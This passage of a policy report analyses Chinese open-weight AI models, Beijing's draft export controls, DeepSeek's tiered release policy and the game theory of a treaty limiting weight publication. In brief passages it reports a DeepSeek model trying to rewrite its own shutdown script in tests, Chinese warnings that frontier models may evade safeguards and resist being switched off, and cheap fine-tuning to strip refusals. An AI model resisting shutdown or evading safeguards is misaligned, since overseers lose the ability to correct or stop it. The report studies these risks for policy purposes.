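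DoorDash had approved 25 Chinese model families for significant use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. It said it could move most of this work to other models almost immediately, but replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. A company of DoorDash's size could therefore manage a ban with a long transition period, but a sudden ban could interrupt its services.

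Small firms have fewer alternatives. At the largest price difference the committees found, a startup spending $1,000 a month on a Chinese model would pay $30,000 for the same number of tokens from an American one. Most would face a smaller increase, and a more capable model may need fewer tokens. A startup might also have to trace the origins of every model in its product without a legal department.

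A ban that covered universities would force researchers to repeat experiments on other models or leave results that colleagues could not legally check. Researchers who study how models work, including some at AISI, could not switch to a hosted American model because they need the weights. An exception for research would reduce the damage, but it would have to cover independent researchers and small laboratories as well as large universities.

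### Whom each measure affects

Foreign states pose a different problem from criminals because they can buy hardware and run models in their own countries. China's security services may also be able to get models directly from Chinese companies, including unpublished ones. Controls on published weights would therefore hardly affect a group such as Vapor Panda.

| Measure | Lawful users | Criminals | Foreign states |
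|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Changes what they use, at some cost | Very little effect | Limits data sent to Chinese services, not attacks |
| EU-style market rules | Better information and safer official products | Very little effect after publication | Little effect, except on companies that want the market |
| Duties on hosts and clouds | Identity checks and fewer models to choose from | Delays and a greater chance of discovery | Little effect |
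| Member-built substitutes | Cheaper alternatives to Chinese models | No protection, and some danger if the models are stronger | Less commercial leverage for Beijing |
| Preparation | Fewer successful attacks | Makes attacks harder, whichever model they use | Makes attacks harder, but well-funded groups can adapt |

Restrictions work best on the people least likely to cause serious harm. That may be acceptable to a member state worried about dependence on China, because companies and government agencies are the users it wants to influence. A member state worried about hacking would do better to fix security flaws, which helps against attacks using any model, and to impose obligations on companies that sell access to the most capable models.

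## Why do Chinese developers publish weights, and will they go on?

Member states can do little about weights that are already public, and developers and officials in China will decide whether more are published. A developer gives up sales when it publishes weights. For example, a company that runs Kimi K3 only for its own internal work owes Moonshot nothing. Most leading Chinese developers have accepted that loss so far, but in the second half of 2026 the government and several developers began to attach conditions to publication.

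### What developers gain from publishing

A shortage of chips is a large part of the reason Chinese developers publish weights. Meinhardt and colleagues begin their account with two shocks in late 2022. In October the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and of chip-making equipment to China, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, where the government had launched a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier.

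A developer needs chips to train its next model and to answer its customers' requests. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese startups have trouble doing both with the chips they can get. Once they publish a model's weights, other companies run it for customers on their own hardware. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July, but hosting companies were selling access to its K3 model on the day the weights came out.

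Wu (2025), in *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考*, a paper in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, describes DeepSeek's approach as three steps: making up for weak hardware with better software, spreading its models through open source, and giving priority to the growth of an ecosystem, meaning the users, tools and products that form around a model.

Publishing weights also wins a Chinese company trust that it would struggle to get otherwise. Many foreign firms hesitate to send data to a server in China, and they don't have to if they run their own copy of the model. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that Chinese companies gave up revenue in return for worldwide adoption, a known brand and real competition with the American laboratories. According to Webster, the attention DeepSeek received also showed other startups that an open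 release helps attract investors and staff.

Chinese companies also share weights to encourage others to build on them, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Outsiders improve the models, but the developer doesn't automatically get the improvements back. Harvey, for example, built Tenet on Kimi K3 and has no general duty to return the result to Moonshot. The developer mainly benefits because programmers write software that works well with its models, which makes the next one easier to adopt.

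Alibaba can hope to earn money more directly because it sells cloud computing. Webster suggests that people who use Qwen might bring more business to Chinese cloud companies. But companies can also run Qwen elsewhere. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on American providers' servers, so Alibaba earns nothing from that work. Meinhardt and colleagues found developers trying several ways to turn adoption into revenue and thought it uncertain whether any would last. A developer that can't earn money from open models has a reason to stop publishing its best ones, even if Beijing wants it to continue.

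DeepSeek gives a less commercial reason. It describes itself as a research team working towards artificial general intelligence, and says it wants to "promote technological inclusivity" by being open. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that openness was an unshakeable principle that applied even to the most powerful models. He added that he did not see what ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had gained by keeping its model closed. AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026) took Liang's remarks from Russian retellings, so the exact wording is uncertain.

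### How much of this is the government's doing?

According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the Chinese government's support has played a substantial part in the success of open models but does not fully explain it. They also warned in December 2025 that the support might not continue. Others give Beijing a larger role. Homeland Security News Wire, for example, described open models as "becoming a tool of Chinese statecraft". Its examples from Japan and Singapore show that foreign governments have come to depend on Chinese weights, but not that Beijing planned this.

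The dates support the more modest view. On 1 April 2025 a brief on the Commerce Ministry's website, MOFCOM's *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* (2025), urged China to take full advantage of the open-source trend and argued that cheaper models would speed up the adoption of related hardware, software and services. DeepSeek had released R1 more than two months earlier, so the brief was advice on how to use a private company's existing success. However, Webster traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to the 2017 AI plan, whose drafters had in mind open-source development and the sharing of technology in general.

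State media have since praised the results. Two days after Moonshot published K3's weights, Xinhua wrote that such models could bridge a global "intelligence gap" by giving poorer countries advanced tools they could afford. Guangming Online reprinted the article as *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

The government could have ended the releases, whatever part it played in starting them, and Webster infers that officials did not see the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He thinks it unlikely that they would change their minds because dissidents might use open models against the Communist Party, a possibility observers often raise. Chinese platforms check users' identities and monitor what they post, the models have some political discipline trained into their weights, and the most capable ones can need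 millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. He considered it entirely possible that hacking that threatened Chinese interests would lead officials to favour control. Two months later, the Commerce Ministry gave the danger of such attacks as a reason for its export proposal.

### From private talks to Z.ai's security review

At a roundtable in May 2026, Chinese legal experts proposed limits on publication. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models inside China or not release them to the public at all. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary.

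In the weeks before 8 July, the Commerce Ministry led meetings with large technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relied on people familiar with the talks. Two of them said the limits under discussion would cover both open and closed models. Officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who can fund AI startups. The scope was unsettled, and the limits might apply only to future models.

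Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Claude Mythos Preview against China. This suggests an aim beyond preventing crime. A government that regards such models as weapons will want to keep its own models from rivals. Beijing had already acted on a similar concern in April, when it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders.

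On the day of the Reuters report, the South China Morning Post quoted the researcher Mark Witzke, who said China "may make the same calculation as the US" once open models became as dangerous as Mythos (Shen, 2026).

On 17 July Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with listeners who took this as a commitment to open weights regardless of the risks, because the second of Xi's four views on AI was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Chinese law on generative AI likewise gives development and security equal weight. Webster thinks Beijing wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

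Developers kept publishing weights after the speech. Moonshot released K3's ten days later. In August Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks while it tested the model and, as Ding and Anderson report, warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. It then published the weights, making GLM-5.3 the strongest open hacking model to date. The delay gave defenders a little time, but two weeks is short compared with the four to eight months by which Chinese models usually trail closed ones.

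In September, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued version 3.0 of its AI safety framework. According to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (Actualno, 2026), the committee warned for the first time that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being switched off.

### The draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The catalogue dates from 2001, and in recent years officials have used it mainly for fields in which other countries depend on China, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials. In 2020 they added algorithms to it after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

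On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI. By ChinaTalk's count, 14 of the 40 technologies would be banned and 26 would need a licence. The bans would include AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to Ding and Anderson. The ministries also proposed restricting exports of large language models' weights and source code above certain thresholds.

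With immediate effect, and until the new catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the authorities before it exports any of the 40 technologies. It has to register if it sells ownership of the technology or licenses it abroad, or passes control of it to a foreign entity, and the ministry may specify other cases later. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete when the rule took effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that had included such an interim system, and thinks that Beijing wants the registration data to make a better final decision.

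It's hard to say how China's proposed export controls would apply to a file on Hugging Face. Publishing under the MIT licence grants rights to everybody, including foreigners, which looks like licensing technology abroad. But the ministry said that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, and that open-source exports would get streamlined procedures such as automatic licences. A spokesperson told the South China Morning Post that open-source technology would be cleared immediately upon filing (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice.

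Automatic clearance fits poorly with the ministry's stated aim of preventing misuse. If the ministry is worried that criminals might attack a power grid, publishing weights to the whole world is the riskiest kind of export, and the one it has most reason to examine. Perhaps officials intend the automatic licence only for ordinary models and would stop a dangerous one under the separate ban on attack tools. The published descriptions don't make clear whether that ban would cover a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking.

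### Which models would need a licence?

Press reports give several criteria for a restricted model:

- its developer trained it on "important data", which China's cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety
- its training took 10²⁶ operations or more
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures that include performance, usage and safety

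The second criterion uses the same figure as the American diffusion rule of January 2025, which also spared published weights.

The reports disagree on whether meeting one criterion is enough for a model to be restricted. In Bloomberg's account, carried by The Straits Times, the restriction covers models trained on important data that have at least two trillion parameters, or that rank in the top ten, so size alone would not be enough. Shivam, relying on the South China Morning Post, says a model can be restricted either for being trained on important data or for meeting the technical thresholds, but doesn't make clear whether it has to meet one of those thresholds or all three.

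The difference matters for Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it clearly passes the size threshold, and Bloomberg names it as an example. K3 is restricted if size alone is enough, but if important data is also necessary, its status depends on what Moonshot trained it on, which outsiders can't check. By the estimate used for the EU threshold (6 × active parameters × training tokens), pre-training K3 would have reached 10²⁶ operations only with about 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro.

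DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 20% below the size threshold. Its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the same estimate, roughly a tenth of the computing threshold. It would need a licence only because of its ranking or, according to Shivam, its training data.

| Model | Total parameters | Two trillion or more? | Estimated pre-training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Unknown; 10²⁶ would take about 160 trillion tokens |
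| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | Yes | Unknown; 10²⁶ would take about 175 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | No | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | No | Unknown; 10²⁶ would take about 420 trillion tokens |

The ranking criterion is the least predictable of the four. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored close to the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's index but came thirteenth on Agent Arena, so it could be in the top ten on one list but not another. If usage counts separately, a cheap model could qualify by being popular, as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 was when it led OpenRouter's weekly traffic in October. A model could also enter or leave the restricted group because a competitor released something better.

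A model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The two-trillion-parameter threshold would not have covered GLM-5.3, which has only 753 billion parameters but roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. The threshold will cover more models as developers train larger ones, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters.

### Access over the internet stays free

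The ministry said foreigners could keep using certain AI services through websites, mobile apps, programming interfaces and online software. A company in Berlin could therefore pay to use K3 on Moonshot's servers, even if Moonshot needed a licence to give the weights to a German cloud provider.

Running a restricted model on foreign infrastructure would count as an export. If the Chinese developer owns that infrastructure, it could qualify for an automatic licence. Z.ai, which sells its models through Amazon's cloud, could face more difficulty if one of its models crossed a threshold. Colville expects that the new requirements could delay or prevent such partnerships for the most capable models.

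These distinctions would favour Chinese companies' own services over foreign hosts. The developer would keep the revenue and could monitor and ban users, as closed American companies do. Foreign customers would lose the privacy that led many of them to choose open weights. This would suit a government trying to prevent misuse as well as one trying to keep a valuable technology at home, so the exemption is weak evidence of which aim is stronger.

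The public consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so only the interim registration was in force. According to a Developers Digest analysis cited by Shivam, the rules would exempt weights that are already public, so people who have downloaded K3 or V4 Pro could keep using them under Chinese law.

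### Alibaba withholds its largest model

Alibaba published the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model in August, under a licence with commercial limits. In the autumn it unveiled the next version of its flagship without releasing the weights. On 4 December TechNode reported that it had released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

Ding and Anderson connect the decision to the government's proposal, and the timing fits. Alibaba also took part in the July talks, so it had advance warning. But the decision may also have been commercial, since a company that sells cloud services earns more when customers have to come to it for the best model. Alibaba's August licence had already moved in that direction, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all had some closed models before the talks. There is no public evidence that an official told Alibaba to withhold the weights.

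Alibaba would preserve much of what it gains from publishing weights by keeping its flagship closed and its small models open. Small models account for most Qwen downloads, and developers can keep building on them. But businesses and researchers cannot run the best Qwen model privately.

### How DeepSeek decides what to publish

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk on 3 December. The company says it remains committed to open weights, and that the usual question is which channel to release a model through and on what conditions. It distributes models through its website, its programming interface and downloadable weights. Each channel now needs its own approval, so a model approved for the website may still be rejected for download.

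DeepSeek rates a model separately in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves without permission. It does this because, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model can trail the frontier on average and still lead in one dangerous skill.

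In each area, DeepSeek compares the candidate with the strongest open-weight model at the time and with the leading closed models. In the tiers below, c, O and F are the capabilities in that area of the candidate, the strongest open-weight model and the closed frontier, respectively.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | c < O | Ordinary safety assessment |
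| L2 | O ≤ c < F | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce risk, tests without service-level safeguards, ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | c ≥ F | As a rule none, unless a red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin; ethics committee's approval |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek has decided it must not reach. At L2 it also considers releasing the model in stages. At L3 DeepSeek has to estimate the risk that remains after its precautions, show that this risk is far enough below the red line, and keep a written record of the finding, which must be traceable according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to iFeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

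Under its policy, DeepSeek will test a model without the filters that run on its servers before publishing the weights. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Testing only the hosted service would therefore have understated how often the downloadable model did this by a factor of more than three.

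Testing without filters still falls short of what a determined user will do to a model. A criminal can also fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals, which costs little, or try to improve its attack skills. Press accounts of the policy mention no test in which DeepSeek's staff fine-tune the model in these ways. If they only switch the filters off, a model could pass because it refuses requests that an altered copy would answer.

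The ethics committee has at least seven members, from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release. The check is still internal, and some committee members have an interest in releasing products. DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, and sets no fixed numerical limits. It has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins, so outsiders will not be able to tell how wide a margin was or whether it was convincing.

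The policy makes one promise that outsiders can check, which is that each future model card will state the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing. That would improve on current practice. Actualno cites an October analysis by SemiAnalysis that found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, or about 31 models.

### How the standard moves

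DeepSeek's tiers are relative, so another company's release can change a model's tier. Suppose DeepSeek judged hacking by ExploitBench and had a candidate that scored 70. In October the strongest published score for an open-weight model was GLM-5.3's 54.4, and the candidate would have been L2. On 5 November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 74.7 in its own tests. DeepSeek's candidate would have dropped to L1 that day, without any change to its weights, and would no longer have needed the committee's approval. (DeepSeek hasn't said that it uses this benchmark.)

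The upper boundary moves in the same way. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better closed model, F rises and a candidate can fall from L3 to L2. Moonshot's aim of not extending the absolute frontier likewise allows more capable models as that frontier advances.

Several developers with identical policies could gradually raise the level of capability that counts as routine. After a careful L2 review, one publishes a model slightly stronger than the best open one. A second company's model, slightly weaker than the first, is now L1 and goes out with an ordinary assessment. A third company publishes a model a little stronger than the first. Every release meets the policy, but after a year the routine level may be far higher than it was at the start.

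The red lines are supposed to stop this, because they depend on how dangerous a model is and not on what rivals have done. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only at L2 and L3. If it held a model back because the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and another company then published a slightly more capable one, DeepSeek's model would become L1. It would no longer need a red-line analysis, though the ordinary safety assessment might still block it.

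One reasonable argument for working this way is that withholding a model protects few people if a stronger one is already available for download. But this marginal-risk argument leaves out cost. Attackers who use the ARTEX framework favoured DeepSeek's Flash models partly because they are cheap. A model that is slightly worse at hacking than its strongest open rival but costs a tenth as much to run could add many attacks, and DeepSeek's comparison of capabilities would still put it in the lowest tier.

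ChinaTechNews describes the reference for the closed comparison as leading closed models available through a programming interface. If member states limited their most dangerous models to vetted users, DeepSeek's staff couldn't test those models and would have to rely on published results. It isn't clear whether such models would count towards F. If they didn't, F would be lower, and DeepSeek would apply its strictest tier sooner.

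### Closing the models, or keeping the power to close them

A series of events supports the view that China is closing its models. Officials discussed limits on open models in July and drafted thresholds in October that Moonshot's and Alibaba's largest models exceed. Alibaba kept its flagship model private. DeepSeek, whose founder had promised in July to open even the strongest models, has now written down conditions under which it won't. In November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said China intended to build security measures into the development of AI.

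But no Chinese authority has publicly blocked a release of weights, and the ministry has offered to clear open-source exports automatically. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 5 November, when the interim registration was in force and the consultation was still open. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered the release, but nobody stopped it. In early December MiniMax announced its 2.74-trillion-parameter M4 and said it would publish the weights, which it would hardly have promised if it expected a refusal.

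DeepSeek hasn't closed anything either. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that the company set up a way to decide whether to withhold models but named none that it would withhold. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that the government's proposal leaves the flow of models open for now, but that Beijing "is making clear that it can" shut it off.

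Thorbecke's reading fits the evidence better. Chinese developers are still short of chips and need foreign users' trust, so their reasons for publishing remain. An outright ban would also give up influence that Beijing has only recently gained. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that China was trying to balance international sales against strategic control, and that it increasingly saw strong hacking ability as a strategic asset. A government with that view would restrict a few models and let developers publish the rest.

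If Beijing or the developers withheld only models at the frontier of hacking or biology, which matter most to an agreement, open models would fall further behind in those capabilities. Rules on vetted access among member states would then stay effective for longer. Ordinary users would notice little, because open models for coding and office work would keep coming. But members couldn't count on the restrictions lasting. China could grant every licence after a change of policy or in retaliation for new chip controls, and DeepSeek can revise its tiers whenever it likes.

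Two decisions in the coming months will help settle which reading is right: whether MiniMax actually publishes M4, and what DeepSeek does with its first model to reach L3 in any area. DeepSeek's decision will be the first real test of whether it is willing to keep one of its best models to itself.

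## Would bringing China into the regime close the gap?

If MiniMax and DeepSeek both held back their strongest models, any other developer with an equally capable one could still publish it. The main argument for including China in a treaty is that the treaty would then cover most of the developers now likely to publish such a model. Even then, it could only affect models that haven't been published yet, so the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay in circulation.

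### Why one publisher is enough

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Keeping a dangerous capability off the internet is a public good because it protects people in every country, including countries that did nothing to help.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) compares three rules for how separate contributions x₁ to xₙ combine into the amount X that everybody gets.

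| Rule | Amount supplied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Slowing climate change |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Eradicating polio |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Diverting an asteroid |

Barrett's 2007 book *Why cooperate?* sorts global public goods in much the same way. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) gives the examples of climate policy, which can succeed without Monaco because its emissions are tiny, and polio, which survives if a single country fails to stamp it out.

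Withholding weights follows the weakest-link rule. If xᵢ is the number of months developer i withholds a model of some dangerous level, the overall delay X is the smallest xᵢ. If seven developers wait a year and the eighth waits one month, X is one month, and the other seven have each given up eleven months of publicity and adoption without lengthening the delay.

Hirshleifer's result for weakest-link goods is fairly encouraging. People who contribute voluntarily usually supply too little of a public good, but the shortfall is much smaller when the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone than when contributions add up. Nobody can leave the work to others, because anyone who does less lowers the level for everyone, including themselves. This reasoning assumes that contributors value the good more than what they give up to provide it. That fits two governments that both fear an engineered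 pathogen, but it fits a startup less well, since publishing a model's weights brings the company users and investors while most of any harm falls on strangers.

Good intentions would not be enough either. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who all care only about the common good and can each take some step alone. If each follows its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best for the group, because the agent who most underestimates the danger can act despite the others' caution. Eight well-meaning developers who assess the same risky model separately would face the same problem.

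### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose eight developers could publish a model at a given level, five of them Chinese, and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so within a year. If n developers are free to publish, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 0.2)ⁿ.

If each of the eight developers independently has a 20% chance of publishing, the chance that none does is 0.8⁸, or 17%. If a treaty stops the five Chinese developers and leaves the other three free, that chance rises to 0.8³, or 51%. If each developer's chance of publishing is spread evenly over time, the average wait until the first publication can be calculated from the same figures.

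| Developers the rules stop | Chance that nobody publishes in a year | Average wait for the first publication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 7 months |
| The three outside China | 33% | 11 months |
| The five in China | 51% | 18 months |
| All eight | 100% | No publication |

Stopping the Chinese developers helps more than stopping the others because there are more Chinese developers. There would still be about an even chance that somebody publishes within the year.

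The assumption of independence matters because the five Chinese developers answer to one government. If a single decision in Beijing determined whether all five published, with the same 20% chance of publication, the chance that none of the eight published would be 0.8 × 0.512, or 41%, even without a treaty. A treaty that stopped the five would raise it only to 51%. Assuming independence therefore exaggerates what Chinese membership would add if Beijing already controls its developers' releases.

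Other links between developers work in the opposite direction. If Chinese weights vanished, American and European publishers could win a larger market and might take more risks. If the chance of publishing rose from 20% to 30% for each of the three remaining developers, the chance that nobody publishes would fall from 51% to 34%.

Giving every developer the same 20% chance of publishing is also unrealistic, because the strongest downloadable models are now Chinese. If the Chinese developers each had a 30% chance and the others 5%, a treaty that stopped the Chinese developers would raise the chance of a year without publication from 14% to 86%. For today's most capable open models, these unequal chances are probably closer to the truth than equal ones.

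However, the number of able developers grows as training methods spread and computing gets cheaper. A level that eight developers can reach this year may be within reach of twenty in two years. If twenty developers are free to publish and each has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody publishes is about 1%. A treaty among the few states that host today's strongest developers would have to keep admitting new members, or it could hold back each capability only for a while.

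### Publishers outside China

The three developers outside China in the example have real counterparts in likely member states. Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all publish weights, and South Korean developers publish models that others build on.

Members would therefore have to restrict their own publishers, and the earlier objection to doing so would be much weaker. Without China, members gain nothing from a limit unless they raise it with every strong Chinese release. If China joined, all the parties could agree on a fixed limit, such as a ban on publishing any model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, and outsiders' releases would not keep forcing them to raise it.

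Beijing would hardly accept a ceiling that didn't also bind American developers. Chinese developers would lose users to an American company if they stopped publishing models above the ceiling and Meta or Nvidia did not. An American negotiator would object just as strongly to a ceiling that bound only American developers.

A fixed ceiling also needs a margin beneath it, because a skilled group could use post-training like Z.ai's on GLM-5.3 to push a model published just under the ceiling over it within months, even in a country that had not signed the agreement.

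Developers might also move to another country. Manus, an agent company, had relocated from China to Singapore before Beijing reversed its sale to Meta. According to ChinaTalk, under the interim registration rule a company can no longer leave Chinese jurisdiction by moving its legal home. Other members would need a similar rule, or a developer could publish from whichever country had the weakest rule.

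### What the parties could check

Arms control treaties are often hard to verify because a state can hide what it has built. A ban on publishing weights is easier to check, because weights do their widest damage when anyone can download them, including inspectors. British, American and Chinese evaluators could all run the same tests on the same file and compare results.

The parties could still dispute test results. AISI and CAISI found different lags for the same DeepSeek model because they used different tasks, and the parties would have much stronger reasons to choose tests that suited them. They would need to agree on the tests, the number of attempts and the amount of further training before anyone published results, and keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

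Detecting a breach after the weights are published would also be too late to undo it. A country caught with too many missiles can destroy them, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A treaty would therefore need a check before publication. K3's release suggests a practical way to do this, since British and American evaluators tested the hosted model before Moonshot released the weights. A treaty could require a longer interval for such tests than K3's eleven days, with a right to object.

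Requiring every party to approve each release could produce too much caution, because the most cautious government would decide every case. If eight reviewers each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless model, at least one would object 83% of the time. A majority vote would avoid both this problem and the one that Bostrom and colleagues describe, but a great power is unlikely to let others outvote it on decisions about its own companies.

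Leaks, theft and private transfers are much harder to detect. Stolen weights can pass between two intelligence services without any public trace. If weights appear online under an anonymous account, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer lost them or released them deliberately, so a government that wanted to break the treaty could claim they were stolen.

Beijing is collecting better information on private transfers than anyone else has. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) writes in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* that the interim registration expressly covers licences for model weights, and ChinaTalk reports that the form includes the recipient, the end user and the end use. Members would learn of a transfer only if China chose to tell them. A treaty could provide for regular summaries, but a government that secretly approved a transfer to a partner's security service would be unlikely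 to include it.

### Treaty first or club first

The case for going straight to a treaty that limits the publication of model weights is that the least restrained developer may set the level of protection for everyone. If so, an agreement without China would bind its members to limits that a company in Hangzhou could undo by publishing its own model, so negotiators should focus on bringing China in. Limits on publication are also a promising subject for a treaty because they would require little of China. It could keep its best models, sell access to them and use them for its own security. It would give up only the right to release them to everyone, and a government that sees hacking ability as a strategic asset has its own reasons not to release them.

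Others would rather start with the countries that are willing. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body overseen by the US government and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. As Clark summarises the plan, leading laboratories would at first voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. The body would design tests and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. Once the tests were shown to work, the arrangement could become formal. Hassabis calls this a strong starting point for shared international standards.

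The plan would give a later treaty a test it needs, since governments can't write a test into an agreement until it exists. But the plan depends on laboratories cooperating. Clark warns in the same newsletter that most AI policy ideas rely on there being a small number of companies whose services governments can influence, and that this assumption fails for a published model like K3.

A club can also give outsiders a reason to join. Anomaly's review compares two environmental treaties. Once enough countries had signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, it imposed trade sanctions on states that stayed out, and most then signed. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound only the 38 wealthiest countries, leaving more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. Anomaly adds that the chemicals Montreal restricted had cheap substitutes, so signing cost much less.

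An AI club that wanted to copy the Montreal Protocol could tie chips and market access to membership. Chips are the strongest inducement because Chinese developers are short of them, but trading them is dangerous. More chips would let Chinese developers catch up faster, and if the treaty later collapsed, members would face rivals who were closer to the frontier and free to publish their model weights. Offering vetted Chinese hospitals, banks and utilities access to the strongest closed models would be safer, although Washington would surely worry about distillation and spying.

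Defenders of open weights object to the aim as well as the method. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on export controls and cyber security, treats open weights as a hedge against losing access to closed models. Anthropic's customers lost such access in June. The paper advises countries to keep copies of weights they have lawfully obtained, and the means to run them, because a government could restrict the download sites too. To a country other than China or the United States, a treaty between those two could look like an agreement to keep everyone else dependent on them.

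The same paper notes a limit to the hedge. Moonshot's guidance for K3 recommends linking 64 or more AI chips, far above the minimum of ten needed to hold the model in memory. Most users of frontier-scale models therefore go through specialised providers, which can still check who their customers are and how they use the models. Open-weight advocates cite this to argue that governments can regulate those providers without restricting publication. The argument is good for ordinary criminals but weaker for foreign states and well-funded gangs, which can buy the hardware.

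### What Beijing and Washington say

China's stated position supports both openness and control. In *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), the state newspaper Global Times defended the draft export catalogue as a sovereign right and said it targeted no particular country. It repeated the offer of automatic clearance for open-source releases and promised that China would help poorer countries build their own AI. It also said that the uncontrolled spread of cutting-edge technology creates risks, and gave tools that generate and alter malicious code as an example.

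Beijing could sign a narrow ban on publishing attack tools without contradicting any of this. A general limit on releasing the weights of strong models would be harder to reconcile with its promises to poorer countries. Outside inspections would be harder still for it to accept, since its whole defence of the catalogue rests on China's right to decide for itself.

Washington may be the larger obstacle. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain "superintelligence", his administration's word for AI, and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* (2026). He also said the technology had some bad elements that needed careful handling. Trump might accept a narrow bargain with Xi, but he is unlikely to sponsor a treaty organisation.

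In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Setting out its aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported his warning against illusions about the two countries' differences.

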